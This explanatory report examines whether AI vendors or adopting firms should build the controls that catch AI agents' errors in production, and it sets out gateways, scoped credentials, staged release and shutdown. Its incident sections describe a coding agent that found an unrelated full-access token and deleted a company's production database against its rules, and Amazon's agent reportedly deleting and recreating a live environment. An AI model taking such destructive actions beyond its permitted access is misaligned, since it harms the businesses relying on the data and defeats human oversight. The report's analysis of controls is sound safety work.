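# Who builds the systems that catch AI agents' errors in production: AI vendors or adopting firms

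## The parties and the tasks of oversight

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using software tools. It can edit a customer's record, send an email, change a website's code or move money. Companies now let agents do these things in production, meaning in the live systems and data that their customers and staff depend on. Agents sometimes make wrong changes, for example because they misread an instruction or pick the wrong account, and other people and programs may act on the result before anyone notices.

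An oversight system, often called the safety net, is the set of controls that prevent, detect, stop and reverse AI agents' errors. Companies disagree about who should build, run and pay for it, partly because several of them are usually involved in a single agent action.

### One action, from instruction to effect

An online shop might use an agent to handle messages from customers whose parcels have gone missing. The shop is the adopting firm, meaning the organisation that uses the agent on its own systems. Its support manager instructs the agent to refund any order that the carrier has marked as lost, and a customer writes in about a $60 order. The shop controls this step, including the wording of the instruction and the decision to give the job to an agent.

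The shop bought the agent from an agent vendor, which built it on a model that a model provider trains and serves. (Sometimes one company is both. "AI vendor" covers the two together where the difference does not matter.) The agent product sends the model the customer's message, the manager's instruction and a list of available tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. The model returns a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text that names the refund tool and fills in the order number and the amount. The tool call does not itself move any money. "The model never runs anything on its own", according to *How tool use works*, a developer guide from Anthropic, a large model provider. The model provider uses training to control how often the model picks the right tool and arguments, but it controls little else about an action like this one.

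The agent product now has to run the call. OpenAI's *Function calling*, the equivalent guide from another model provider, describes the same sequence and also leaves execution to the application that called the model. To act on the payment system, the application needs a credential, which is a key or token with a scope that limits what it can be used to do. The shop and the agent vendor therefore share control of this step. The shop issues the credential and chooses its scope. The agent vendor writes the code that runs the call immediately, checks it against a rule, or holds it at an approval gate until a person or another program permits it.

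That code can also take choices away from the model. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in values the application already has. If the customer has already picked the order from a menu, the refund tool should not take the order number from the model. The code should supply it, so that the model cannot name the wrong order.

Last, the payment company receives the request, checks the credential and sends the $60. In this example it is the platform provider, the company whose service carries out the agent's action. In other cases that would be a cloud host or a database service. The platform provider controls what its service will accept, so the payment company could ask for a second confirmation of a large refund, or hold every refund for an hour before paying. The result goes back to the agent product, which passes it to the model, and the model either produces another tool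 call or writes the reply to the customer. A long task can repeat this loop hundreds of times. The ordered record of these model calls, tool calls and results is called the trace.

The division of roles varies somewhat by tool. Anthropic runs web searches and some code on its own servers, so for those tools the model provider also executes the calls. For shell commands, file editing and control of a desktop or browser, Anthropic publishes the call format and trains its models on it, but the customer's application executes the calls. Anthropic says most tool traffic goes to tools that customers define themselves. For these, the model receives a description of the tool and the result it returns, but not the tool's code. A firm that writes its own agent is both agent vendor and adopting firm, an overlap expressly allowed for in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance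 from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard under which a small program called an MCP server wraps a service so that any compatible agent can use it. The specification requires the agent product to obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, but states that the protocol cannot enforce this. An approval gate therefore exists only if the agent product's builder includes one or someone else adds one from outside.

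An oversight supplier is a company that sells monitoring, control or recovery tools for agents made by others. *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026), an analysis from the technology news outlet SiliconANGLE, describes the large security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks as competing to become the control layer around their customers' agents.

### What an oversight system does

Preventing an error means making it impossible, or at least catching it before it takes effect. The shop can give its agent a credential that allows refunds of up to $100 and nothing else, so that no misunderstanding can lead to a $5,000 payment or a deleted customer account. IMDA recommends permissions that are as narrow as the task allows, limited in time, and generally no wider than those of the person who delegates the work. Approval gates are also a form of prevention. IMDA recommends them before high-stakes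 actions, before irreversible ones such as permanent deletion, outgoing messages and payments, and before behaviour that is unusual for the agent.

Detecting an error means finding out that a wrong action has happened. Each night, a program at the shop could compare the day's refunds with the carrier's list of lost parcels and flag any refund for a parcel that arrived. This kind of detection needs the trace, or some other record of what the agent did, and something to compare it with. Without the carrier's list, a refund for a delivered parcel looks normal to the payment company.

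Stopping means keeping the agent from doing more damage. For example, a supervisor who sees eleven flagged refunds can revoke the agent's credential so that the twelfth fails. Some stops are automatic. IMDA suggests that a system refuse actions by default when the people who should approve them can't be reached.

Reversing means repairing the effects of an agent's error. If the agent wrongly changed an order's status to "lost", the shop can use a rollback, which returns a system to its state before the change. A rollback in the shop's own database cannot recover money that has reached the customer's bank or unsend an email. Those require a compensating action, a new action that offsets one that cannot be erased. For example, the shop could make a new charge to the customer's card and send a second email explaining it.

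Current guidance seems to cover repair less than the other tasks. IMDA's list of the components that make an agent safe and reliable includes access controls, guardrails, human approvals, and logging and monitoring, but no means of undoing what the agent did. IMDA mentions reversibility earlier, as a factor for firms to weigh when they assess the risk of an agent's actions. SiliconANGLE calls recovery possibly the least mature part of the arrangement.

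### Three meanings of "responsible"

People who say that a vendor or a customer "is responsible" for catching an agent's errors may mean that the party should build the control, operate it from day to day, or bear the loss when it fails. Much of the disagreement is hard to follow without separating these meanings.

Suppose an oversight supplier sells the shop a monitor that flags suspicious refunds. The shop's finance team runs it, chooses the threshold above which it raises an alert, and reads the alerts. The shop also negotiated a term in its contract with the agent vendor under which the vendor repays refunds that the agent issued in error. One weekend the agent refunds 300 parcels that had in fact arrived, each for a sum just under the threshold, and the monitor stays silent. The oversight supplier built the control, the shop operated it, and the agent vendor pays. The vendor had no say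 over the threshold. (An agent vendor with good lawyers would probably have insisted on one, or refused the term.)

SiliconANGLE draws similar distinctions. It defines responsibility as who performs a control or task, accountability as who must answer for the result, and liability as who ultimately bears the cost. Its "responsibility" is close to operating a control, and its "liability" is the same as bearing the loss. "Accountability" is harder to pin down, because a shop may have to answer to its customers for a bad refund regardless of who built the monitor or who ultimately pays. A government framework that calls a firm accountable therefore doesn't settle who writes the code or who bears the cost.

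### Why the question became pressing

When software only answered questions, a person usually had to act on a wrong answer before it had consequences. That human step is disappearing from some workflows. As evidence, *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that the share of "action" tools, which let agents edit files, run code or make payments, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

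The number comes from Merlin Stein's *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Stein collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers. A language model classified each tool as perception (reads data), reasoning (analyses data) or action (changes something outside the agent). Human experts who checked samples agreed with the classifications about four times in five. Stein then weighted the tools by monthly downloads from NPM and PyPI, the standard public registries for JavaScript and Python software. The 27% and the 65% are shares of those downloads. Without the weighting, action tools make up 36% of the published tools.

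This makes the figure much less direct than it sounds. A download is an installation, and a tool installed once may run ten thousand times or never. Download data existed for only 3,854 of the servers, about a fifth. The study also counts each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it, so installing a browser-control server with twenty commands adds twenty uses. Most of the growth came from browser and computer control. Servers for software development and other IT work make up 90% of server downloads. "Action" includes editing a file in a sealed test environment as well as transferring cryptocurrency. Stein warns that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out rather than what companies run routinely. The starting figure is also slightly uncertain, because a chart caption in *How are AI Agents used?*, the UK AI Security Institute's own summary of the study, gives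 24%.

The direction is probably still right. The rise was steeper among servers from registered companies, from 21% to 71%, and total downloads grew from about 80,000 to 14 million in roughly a year. The study cannot show how many agents change live systems, or how often they do so unsupervised. One survey that Stein cites found that 68% of deployers limit how far their agents run on their own, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervenes.

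A better reason for urgency may be that errors have already reached production and nobody had clearly taken on catching them. Stein mentions agents that deleted live databases and exposed the records of hundreds of thousands of patients. The deletion of data at the company PocketOS is a much-debated case. Srikumar and Nguyen point to an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. They also observe that the records a monitor would need are spread across several companies that do not share them. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project under the standards body OASIS, writes in its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) that when an incident crosses company lines and detection, containment and repair have no named owners, the response stalls while each party blames another.

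### Three views, and where they part

One view is that the adopting firm should be responsible for oversight because it chose the task and granted the permissions. In line with this view, IMDA holds that organisations that deploy agents remain accountable for what the agents do. A second view is that AI vendors should be responsible because they design the agent and could build a protection once for all their customers. CoSAI extends the shared responsibility model of cloud computing and would divide the duties by layer of technology, with exactly one accountable party for each component.

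These views differ on who can see an error in time, since one company may hold the trace while another knows what the right outcome was. They also differ on who can undo an action, which may depend on a copy of the data that only the platform provider keeps. A third difference is whether people can review actions as fast as agents take them, because an approval gate does little if the reviewer approves everything. The last is who bears the loss, which contracts and law may place on a company that neither built nor ran the control that failed.

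## Two production failures and the dispute over blame

In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small software company. PocketOS and its cloud host then publicly disagreed about who was at fault. Two months earlier, Amazon had disputed a newspaper's account of its own agent's role in an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud division.

Four separate companies had a part in the PocketOS deletion, whereas in the AWS case Amazon sold the agent, used it and ran the platform it acted on. Most of the public evidence in both cases comes from people with a stake in who is blamed, so the most reliable facts are those both sides accept.

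### What happened at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that rental businesses, mainly car rental companies, use for reservations, payments and customer records. It stored its data with Railway, a cloud host, and used a coding agent from Cursor that ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

Most of the detail about the agent's behaviour comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post on X by the company's founder, Jer Crane, from Saturday 25 April. He dates the deletion to the previous afternoon, and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page also gives 24 April. By his account, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it met a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at Railway. It looked for a credential to do this and found a Railway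 token in an unrelated file. It then sent one delete command to Railway's API, the interface programs use to give Railway instructions. The volume held the production database, and Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, prints the same command. He confirms that the token was stored on the user's machine, that it gave access to everything in the account, and that the API ran the deletion immediately with no way to undo it. These facts make Railway look bad, so its agreement is good evidence for them. Abdelwahab also writes that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. His agreement adds less here, because Railway could see the request that reached its API but probably not the instructions PocketOS had given the agent, so he may be repeating Crane.

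The "confession" in Crane's title is the agent's answer when he asked why it had deleted the volume. According to this answer, the agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken its rules. The answer is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a language model asked to explain a mistake will generate a plausible explanation from the conversation so far, whether or not that explanation is correct.

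The text is more useful as evidence of the rules that were in place. Crane says the rules it cites are consistent with Cursor's documented instructions to the model and with his own project's rules. One of them forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git is a tool for tracking changes to code, and deleting a storage volume through a cloud host's API is not a git command, so the rule as worded didn't cover this action. Any reader would still understand that the rule's author wouldn't want the database deleted either. The text also quotes what seems to be a general instruction never to guess.

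### What the token allowed

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He writes that Railway gave no warning that the token could also delete production storage, and that PocketOS would never have stored it if anyone there had known. He describes every Railway token as "effectively root", meaning it can do anything in the account, and says users had been asking for tokens with narrower permissions for years.

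According to Abdelwahab, narrower tokens existed. A Railway token can cover a whole account, one workspace or one project, and a project token can be limited further to one environment, such as staging. There is also OAuth, a standard way for a user to grant an outside application specific permissions. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest path gave the token more access than the work needed.

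Crane and Abdelwahab contradict each other on whether a token could be limited to one environment. Otherwise, they are partly talking about different things. Crane wanted a token limited by type of action, one that could only change domains. Abdelwahab mostly describes limits on where a token works, and he mentions finer permissions only for OAuth. A token limited to staging should have prevented this deletion, but a production token issued for managing domains might still have been able to delete production storage.

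### When the data came back, and how much of it

At first the backups seemed to have gone too. Crane writes that Railway kept a volume's backups inside the same volume, and he quotes its documentation as saying that wiping a volume deletes them all. PocketOS restored the latest copy he could recover, which was three months old. Its customers could operate again, but without the reservations and accounts created since then. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their reservations. Crane spent the day helping those businesses rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

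He had alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes of the deletion. Cooper replied that it "1000% shouldn't be possible". More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. (The same post complains that Cooper had not responded publicly. Since it also quotes his reply, Crane presumably meant that nothing more substantial had followed.)

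The recovery came on Sunday 26 April, two days after the deletion. Crane announced it on X that day, according to Leib's ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026). Leib calls Sunday the day after the incident, which conflicts with Crane's own dating. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces the announcement with the date 27 April, which a time zone difference would explain.

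Press reports also give Railway's response time as both 30 hours and 30 minutes, because the two figures start from different events. Crane counted the 30 hours from the deletion, while Cooper told ABC that his team restored the backups 30 minutes after he connected with Crane. It is less clear why they didn't connect sooner. Crane told ABC that Cooper stepped in "the moment he found out", which is hard to reconcile with Crane's earlier statement that he had notified Cooper within ten minutes.

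Reports that PocketOS lost three months of data are based on Crane's Saturday post, which he wrote before the recovery. Afterwards, Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was back up "with all their data". Crane announced only that Railway had "recovered the data", and he mentioned no gap when he later spoke to ABC. Tom's Hardware concluded that the data had come back "apparently in full". Railway probably recovered everything the agent had deleted, though the claim that it recovered "all" the data is Railway's own.

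The deletion still left records to reconcile. PocketOS's customers had been working from an old copy of the data that lacked their newest accounts, even though the payment company Stripe was still billing those accounts. Before the recovery, Crane expected the mismatch to take weeks to clean up. Abdelwahab does not describe how anyone combined the recovered data with bookings made in the meantime.

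Abdelwahab explains that the backups looked unavailable on the customer's screen because the delete command had spread to them from the volume. Railway keeps the backups that a customer has configured and, separately, off-site "disaster backups" for every customer in case of events such as hardware failure. He does not say which kind Railway used for the recovery.

### Whom the parties blamed for the deletion

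Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway. He complained that Cursor advertised protections that did not work. Cursor's documentation describes guardrails that can stop tool calls from damaging production, and its Plan Mode is supposed to keep the agent from changing anything until a person approves. Crane pointed out that in December 2025 a Cursor team member acknowledged a "critical bug" in how the product enforced Plan Mode, after an agent deleted files despite an instruction to stop. Crane did not say whether PocketOS had Plan Mode switched on.

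He called Railway's failures "arguably worse" because they came from the platform's design and so affected every customer with production data there. Besides the token, the backups and the slow answer, he objected that the API asked for no confirmation before it deleted a production volume. A commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News found this odd, since an API takes commands from programs and has nowhere for anyone to type "DELETE". Crane's post offers a possible answer, which is to require approval through a separate channel, such as a text message or email, that the agent could not complete by itself.

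Crane also criticised Railway for promoting its MCP server on 23 April, the day before the deletion. He said the server used the same authorization model as the API. Abdelwahab describes a safer arrangement in which the user logs in through a browser, the tokens expire quickly and the agent gets a fixed set of tools. The agent at PocketOS did not use this server, so the deletion is not evidence for either description.

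Crane left the question of Anthropic's responsibility for a later post. He anticipated the reply that he should have used a better model, and answered that Opus 4.6 was the flagship. He didn't list any failures by PocketOS, and said the firm had stored the token because Railway gave no warning.

Railway put more weight on the agent and the token. In a statement to ABC, quoted by Leib, Cooper described a "rogue customer AI" that had received a token with full permissions and called a legacy endpoint, an older entry point to the API. The phrase "customer AI" identifies the agent as the customer's. Abdelwahab also says the agent bypassed protections Railway had already built, but he accepts that the API lacked one of them and that the token process needs work.

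ABC asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, and Tom's Hardware reported that it had seen no statement from either about their part in the deletion. (Leib's report calls Cursor Railway's product, which is wrong and would change who was answerable for what.)

Railway is the only party known to have changed its systems. Deletions through the API now wait 48 hours before they become final, as deletions from Railway's dashboard already did, and Railway added a delay to the deletion of backups. It also promised to review how customers choose a token's scope. Cooper told ABC that the further improvements Railway was discussing with Crane had been in development before the incident. In his post, Crane advises other Railway customers to audit their tokens and keep copies of their data elsewhere, but he describes no new controls at PocketOS there or in the remarks ABC quoted. After the recovery, he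 offered to help improve Railway's tools, and he told ABC that he would keep using AI every day.

### The outage at AWS

On 19 February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's own AI coding tools had played a part in at least two outages. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four sources told the newspaper about a 13-hour interruption in mid-December 2025. They said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system that customers used. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the system ran.

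The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers who ran them and gave the tools the same permissions. A change like this one normally needed a second person's approval, but the engineers did not need it in this case. A senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervening, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

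Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. It attributed the December event to "user error" in the form of a misconfigured role, which in AWS is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or through manual action. The event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 geographic regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. An AWS spokesperson told TechRadar (*Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, 2026) that the region was one of two in mainland China.

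Amazon had already given the Financial Times much of this defence, saying that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that it was a coincidence that AI tools were involved. Amazon and the newspaper therefore agree that an AI tool was involved. But TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon's rebuttal neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a production environment. The rebuttal also calls the interruption "brief" without saying how long it lasted. The claims that Kiro deleted the environment and that the interruption lasted 13 hours both come from the newspaper's anonymous sources.

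The other outage in the newspaper's report involved Amazon Q Developer, another of Amazon's AI coding tools. Amazon told the Financial Times that this incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". In its rebuttal, Amazon then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", which many readers would take to mean that it never happened. An AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire, a technology news site, that the event did happen, but elsewhere in Amazon, so the remaining disagreement is about which part of the company it affected.

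### "User error" inside one company

The two accounts of the December outage differ less than the dispute over blame implies. In both, someone had more access than they should have had, and a change went into production that another person would probably have questioned. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have made the same mistake, but that doesn't answer the senior employee's complaint about how likely the mistake was, which was that an agent left alone with a problem would foreseeably cause trouble. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, which is weaker than evidence that they are equally common.

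Amazon also said that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before any action, and that users configure what it may do. The engineers may have turned off this approval gate for some actions, or someone may have approved the deletion without realising what it would do. Amazon has not said publicly whether either happened. Its phrase "user error" could describe either a missing gate or a person's failure to use the gate properly.

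After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production and added staff training. It referred to "numerous safeguards" but named only these two. The Decoder argues that adding such measures only afterwards fits poorly with Amazon's claim of user error. This doesn't seem right, because a second reviewer can catch a person's mistake as well as an agent's, so Amazon would have had reason to add one in either case. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that nobody should have that much access to production without peer review, "AI or not".

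Amazon was both agent vendor and adopting firm, so it had no supplier to sue or customer to compensate for the agent's mistake. People still argued over whether to blame the tool or its user. Amazon's spokespeople blamed the way an engineer's access was set up, while employees who spoke to the Financial Times pointed to the freedom that engineers had given the agent. One likely reason for the company's position is that it also sells Kiro to other companies, which, as GeekWire notes, makes stories about AI-caused outages particularly unwelcome. The employees may have had their own motives, since the newspaper's sources claimed, according to TechRadar, that Amazon wants 80% of its developers to use AI tools every week. Fortune (2026) describes a similar disagreement over AI's part in incidents at Amazon's retail business in March 2026.

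Amazon was both the vendor and the adopter, so it could have changed Kiro, the way its engineers used it, or both. The safeguards it named all apply to its engineers rather than to Kiro.

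## The view that adopting firms should own oversight

Some executives and consultants would put most controls on the side of the people who use the agent, as Amazon did with its new ones, no matter who sold the agent. They think the firm that deploys an agent should decide what it may do, run the controls that enforce that decision, and be able to stop the agent.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, published the fullest recent statement of this view, *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, on 10 October 2026. Nadella (2026) proposes that companies treat AI models as they treat employees with access to important systems. Companies limit these employees' access and log what they do, because even well-meaning employees can make mistakes or be compromised by outsiders. He wants to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it", and writes that a model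 provider's assurances do not relieve a company of responsibility for what a model does on its behalf.

A firm can own oversight in this sense without writing all the software. Nadella says organisations should be able to decide what a model can access and do, but he leaves open who makes the tools. *Separating the supply of intelligence from the authority to act* (2026), an essay from Cognizant, a large IT services company, calls for an "enterprise-owned control layer" that stays in place when the firm switches models. The firm could buy most of the parts even for that layer, as long as it sets the rules and operates the layer itself.

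### The argument

The argument for this view starts with the adopting firm knowing things its vendors don't. Suppose a shop's AI agent refunds a customer $60 for a lost parcel. Without the shop's records, neither the model provider nor the payment company can tell whether the parcel was lost and the refund was right. The shop also knows that a wrong refund costs it $60, while a wrong change to its tax records could cost far more.

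Firms often know less about their own systems than this premise requires. Amrit Jassal, chief technology officer of the software company Egnyte, complained in IT Brew's *AI agents continue to drive tech industry* that the industry still struggles to understand what content it has and who can access it. PocketOS's founder said the company did not know that a token it had created for web domains could delete its storage. The premise is more plausible about what counts as a correct outcome than about which systems an agent can reach.

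A second premise is that the firm grants the agent's access. An agent can't change anything in production without a credential, and someone at the adopting firm usually provides it and could have refused or issued a narrower one. But the firm can only choose from the scopes the platform provider offers. Crane wanted a token that could only change domains, and Railway seems to have had no ordinary token of that kind.

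The firm also answers for the result. If a bank's agent moves money without authorisation, the bank has to explain this to its clients and regulators, as an adviser to companies points out in an essay for Observer. This gives the bank a strong reason to make sure that good controls exist. It doesn't show that the bank would build them better than a vendor could. (A restaurant answers for food poisoning and still buys its refrigerators.)

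The last premise is that a check should be independent of what it checks. The same essay gives the example of the British bank Barings, which the trader Nick Leeson brought down in 1995 with about £827 million in concealed losses. Leeson ran the bank's trading operation in Singapore and also controlled the back office that recorded and settled his trades, so the people who should have exposed the losses worked for him. The essay concludes that an agent must not run or be able to edit the only official log of its own actions, and that consequential actions need a second approver.

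Nadella likewise thinks that no model should verify its own work. He recommends having models test each other, but warns that this can leave a firm using one opaque model to check another. He therefore wants the controls on what a model can access and do to sit outside the model. He traces this to a security principle from the 1970s, that a program must not be able to bypass or tamper with the mechanism that enforces its permissions.

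Barings supports keeping an agent away from its own records, but it is a weaker argument for giving oversight to the adopting firm, because Barings was itself in that position. It employed the trader and owned both offices, and its management did not act promptly when internal auditors flagged the weakness the year before. An oversight supplier or a platform provider could also keep an independent record. The case mainly counts against relying on an agent vendor whose product both takes the actions and writes the only log of them.

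### Who holds the view, and what they sell

Microsoft has a commercial interest in this arrangement. NDTV's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Calls For 'Emergency Brake' On Advanced AI* notes that the company makes its own AI product, Copilot, and supplies models and infrastructure to corporate customers. If firms want controls that work with any model, Microsoft is well placed to sell them. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns of a small number of AI systems*, about an earlier Nadella essay, observes that OpenAI and Anthropic are building whole product ecosystems around their models. That could give them the kind of concentrated position Microsoft usually claims for itself. A norm of keeping control separate from the model would work against that concentration.

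Business Standard's *Satya Nadella warns of AI insider risks, seeks stronger safety controls* lists two supporters of Nadella's view, Mustafa Suleyman and Aaron Levie. Suleyman runs Microsoft's AI division, so his support adds little to Nadella's. Levie is chief executive of Box, which stores and manages companies' documents. Cognizant sells the kind of implementation work it recommends, and the Observer essayist advises companies on AI. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that adopting firms should own oversight.

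Government security agencies have no such product to sell. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends many of the same controls. But its advice on design is mainly for developers, and its advice on deployment and operation is for both vendors and the organisations that run agents. It therefore supports the controls more clearly than it supports sole ownership by the adopting firm.

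### Building the controls around one refund agent

Under this view, for example, the shop whose agent refunds lost parcels would build five controls, all outside the agent.

The shop begins by giving the agent its own identity. Agents often run under the login of whoever created them. Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, quote a healthcare governance professional who warns that someone with access to patient records can build an agent and share it with a colleague who lacks that access, and the colleague can then reach the records through the agent. At the shop, an agent running under the support manager's login could do anything she can, including closing customer accounts, and its mistakes would appear in the logs as hers. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic keys, keeping a registry of agents, and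 denying access to any agent not in it. The shop registers its refund agent and allows it three tools, for looking up orders, looking up parcels and issuing refunds.

Then the shop narrows the agent's credentials. The agencies advise firms to replace permanent keys with credentials that expire when the job is done. When a customer writes about a missing $60 order, the shop's system could issue a token that permits one refund on that order, for at most $60, within the next ten minutes. If an agent found this token in an unrelated file a week later, as the PocketOS agent found Railway's, the token would have expired. If the payment company doesn't offer tokens this narrow, the shop can keep a broader credential where the agent cannot read it and enforce the limits itself.

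It enforces them at a gateway, a program that every tool call must pass through before it reaches the payment company. The gateway checks each call against the shop's written policy. That policy might allow a refund only if the carrier lists the parcel as lost, the amount is no more than the customer paid, and the shop has not already refunded the order. Refunds above $100 would also need a person's approval. Some calls would then turn out as follows.

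| The agent's call | What the gateway finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refund $60 | The carrier lists the parcel as lost | Allowed |
| Refund $60 | The carrier shows the parcel as delivered | Refused |
| Refund $240 | The parcel is lost, but the amount is over $100 | Held for a person |
| Refund $45 | The carrier's system does not respond | Held for a person |
| Close a customer's account | The agent has no permission for this tool | Refused |
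| Refund $60 | The parcel is lost, and nothing shows that staff have already posted a replacement | Allowed, wrongly |

The gateway misses the last error because the policy has no rule about replacements. Only the shop could have known to add one, which supports the premise about the firm's knowledge. The missed error also shows that how well the gateway works depends on how well the shop remembers its own business practices.

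The gateway has to check every call, because permissions that were safe when the agent started may not be safe later. The agencies describe a hypothetical customer support agent that receives broad access at start-up and then relies on stored permission decisions. An attacker takes over a scheduling add-on, uses those decisions to reach account management functions, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking each request afresh would leave the attacker able to do far less. The gateway should also keep its own log where the agent cannot edit it, which gives the shop the separation that Barings lacked. These measures fail if the agent can bypass the gateway, for example because a developer has left a payment key in a file the agent can open.

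The fourth control is a staged release. The agencies recommend widening an agent's access and autonomy step by step, and narrowing them after failures. In TechTarget's *Controlling AI models is harder than building them*, Judah Phillips, chief AI and product officer at Squark AI, gave a similar sequence in which an AI system first assists, then recommends, then takes approved actions, and finally acts alone within limits. The shop could first have the agent draft refunds for staff to issue, then send it 5% of lost-parcel messages and leave the rest to staff.

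If the shop gets 2,000 such messages a week, the agent handles 100 of them. A flaw that affects one message in fifty would then cause about two wrong refunds a week, instead of forty if the agent handled every message. The small share also limits how fast the shop learns. An agent that errs on one message in a hundred has a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of getting through a week without an error, so one clean week is weak evidence. Its chance of getting through three weeks without an error is about 5%, so three clean weeks are a better reason to raise the share.

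The shop also needs a tested way to shut the agent off. Nadella compares this to an emergency brake that an authorised person can use mid-task. At the shop, the brake could be a gateway setting that blocks every call from the refund agent. Staff would then revoke the agent's tokens and take over its messages. A rehearsal would probably reveal that a refund can be forwarded by the gateway just before the stop and still be unconfirmed by the payment company. If staff assume that this refund failed and issue it again, the customer is refunded twice and gets $120. The shutdown procedure therefore has to include asking the payment company what it has already paid.

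### A laboratory that designed its own controls

The Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray research facility at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, has agents that help run experiments and analyse data. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes how its staff think such agents should connect to instruments. The staff treat an instrument-control agent as a fallible operator, and they do not count written instructions to the model as a safety boundary because the model may misread or misapply them. They want limits on a motor's range and speed built into the instrument's firmware or control software, or failing that into the fixed code of the agent's tool, so that a dangerous request fails before it reaches the hardware.

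They also recommend a gateway between the agent's computer and the control system. By default, the agent could read values through it but change nothing, and staff would open only the channels a task requires. The restriction would apply to any agent product, and changing the agent's code could not lift it.

One component already in use is a tool server called BAIT MCP. It passes an agent's commands to a queue that executes one operation at a time, so if the agent tries to move a motor during a scan, the queue rejects the command. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the queue cannot check commands that reach the hardware by another route, such as when an operator moves a motor by hand. BAIT MCP also has no approval gate, because its builders wanted approvals handled in the agent product, where the operator can see them. If someone connects an agent product that lacks a gate, the agent's commands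 will move the hardware without anyone reviewing them. Putting one organisation in charge of oversight does not prevent this kind of mistake, because one of its teams can still wrongly assume that another has built the gate.

The builders are describing their own design, and much of the paper is recommendations, so it is better evidence that an adopter can design such controls than that the controls catch most errors. The facility is also unusual, because its machines had their own safety systems before it used any agents, and the paper has more than 40 authors. But dozens of its experiment stations use the same standard format to describe their instruments, so a single tool server can serve them all. Firms that run similar software could perhaps share the cost of controls in the same way.

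### How far other firms have got

Many firms have so far managed the risk by giving agents little to do. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), an interview study of twelve companies, rates each company's most advanced production use of AI in software development on a scale from 0 to 5. Seven companies were at level 1, where assistants help to write, debug or explain code. Four were at level 2, where agents do bounded tasks such as reviewing code or analysing faults, and people, tests or other guardrails check the output before it goes further. The remaining company was at level 3.

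*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), by Pan and colleagues, also supports this view. They surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom worked on deployed agents, and interviewed 20 teams. Stein's 68% figure for limits on how far agents run alone comes from this survey. The survey also found that 74% of production agents depend mainly on human evaluation, according to the summary in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026). Both percentages describe agents in production, so they are presumably based on the 86 practitioners rather than all 306.

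In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 50.5% of software practitioners said they set up guardrails through configuration or "skills" before the agent starts. A configuration setting can be a real barrier, but a skill is a set of written instructions that the model reads, which Du and colleagues would not accept as a boundary. The share of practitioners who set limits that an agent cannot ignore is therefore probably lower.

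The other evidence comes largely from companies that sell oversight products. Elsayed and Jones, who work for the AI governance software company Credo AI, interviewed ten practitioners and experts and drew on a survey of 370 executives involved in AI governance. Of the executives, 80.2% rated automatic safeguards that block policy violations as critical or highly critical, which indicates demand for these safeguards rather than their use. The interviews suggest that use lags behind demand. One practitioner asked, "Where's the kill switch in the chain?" Some companies had thousands of agents without comparable governance.

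Optro, another seller of governance software, found in a survey that 45% of respondents knew or suspected that colleagues often deployed agents without formal approval or review. It also found that 34% of organisations had acted on improper information from an agent. IT Brew, which reported the survey, gives no sample size. Cognizant writes that few companies have invested in circuit breakers, its term for shut-off controls, but gives no figure.

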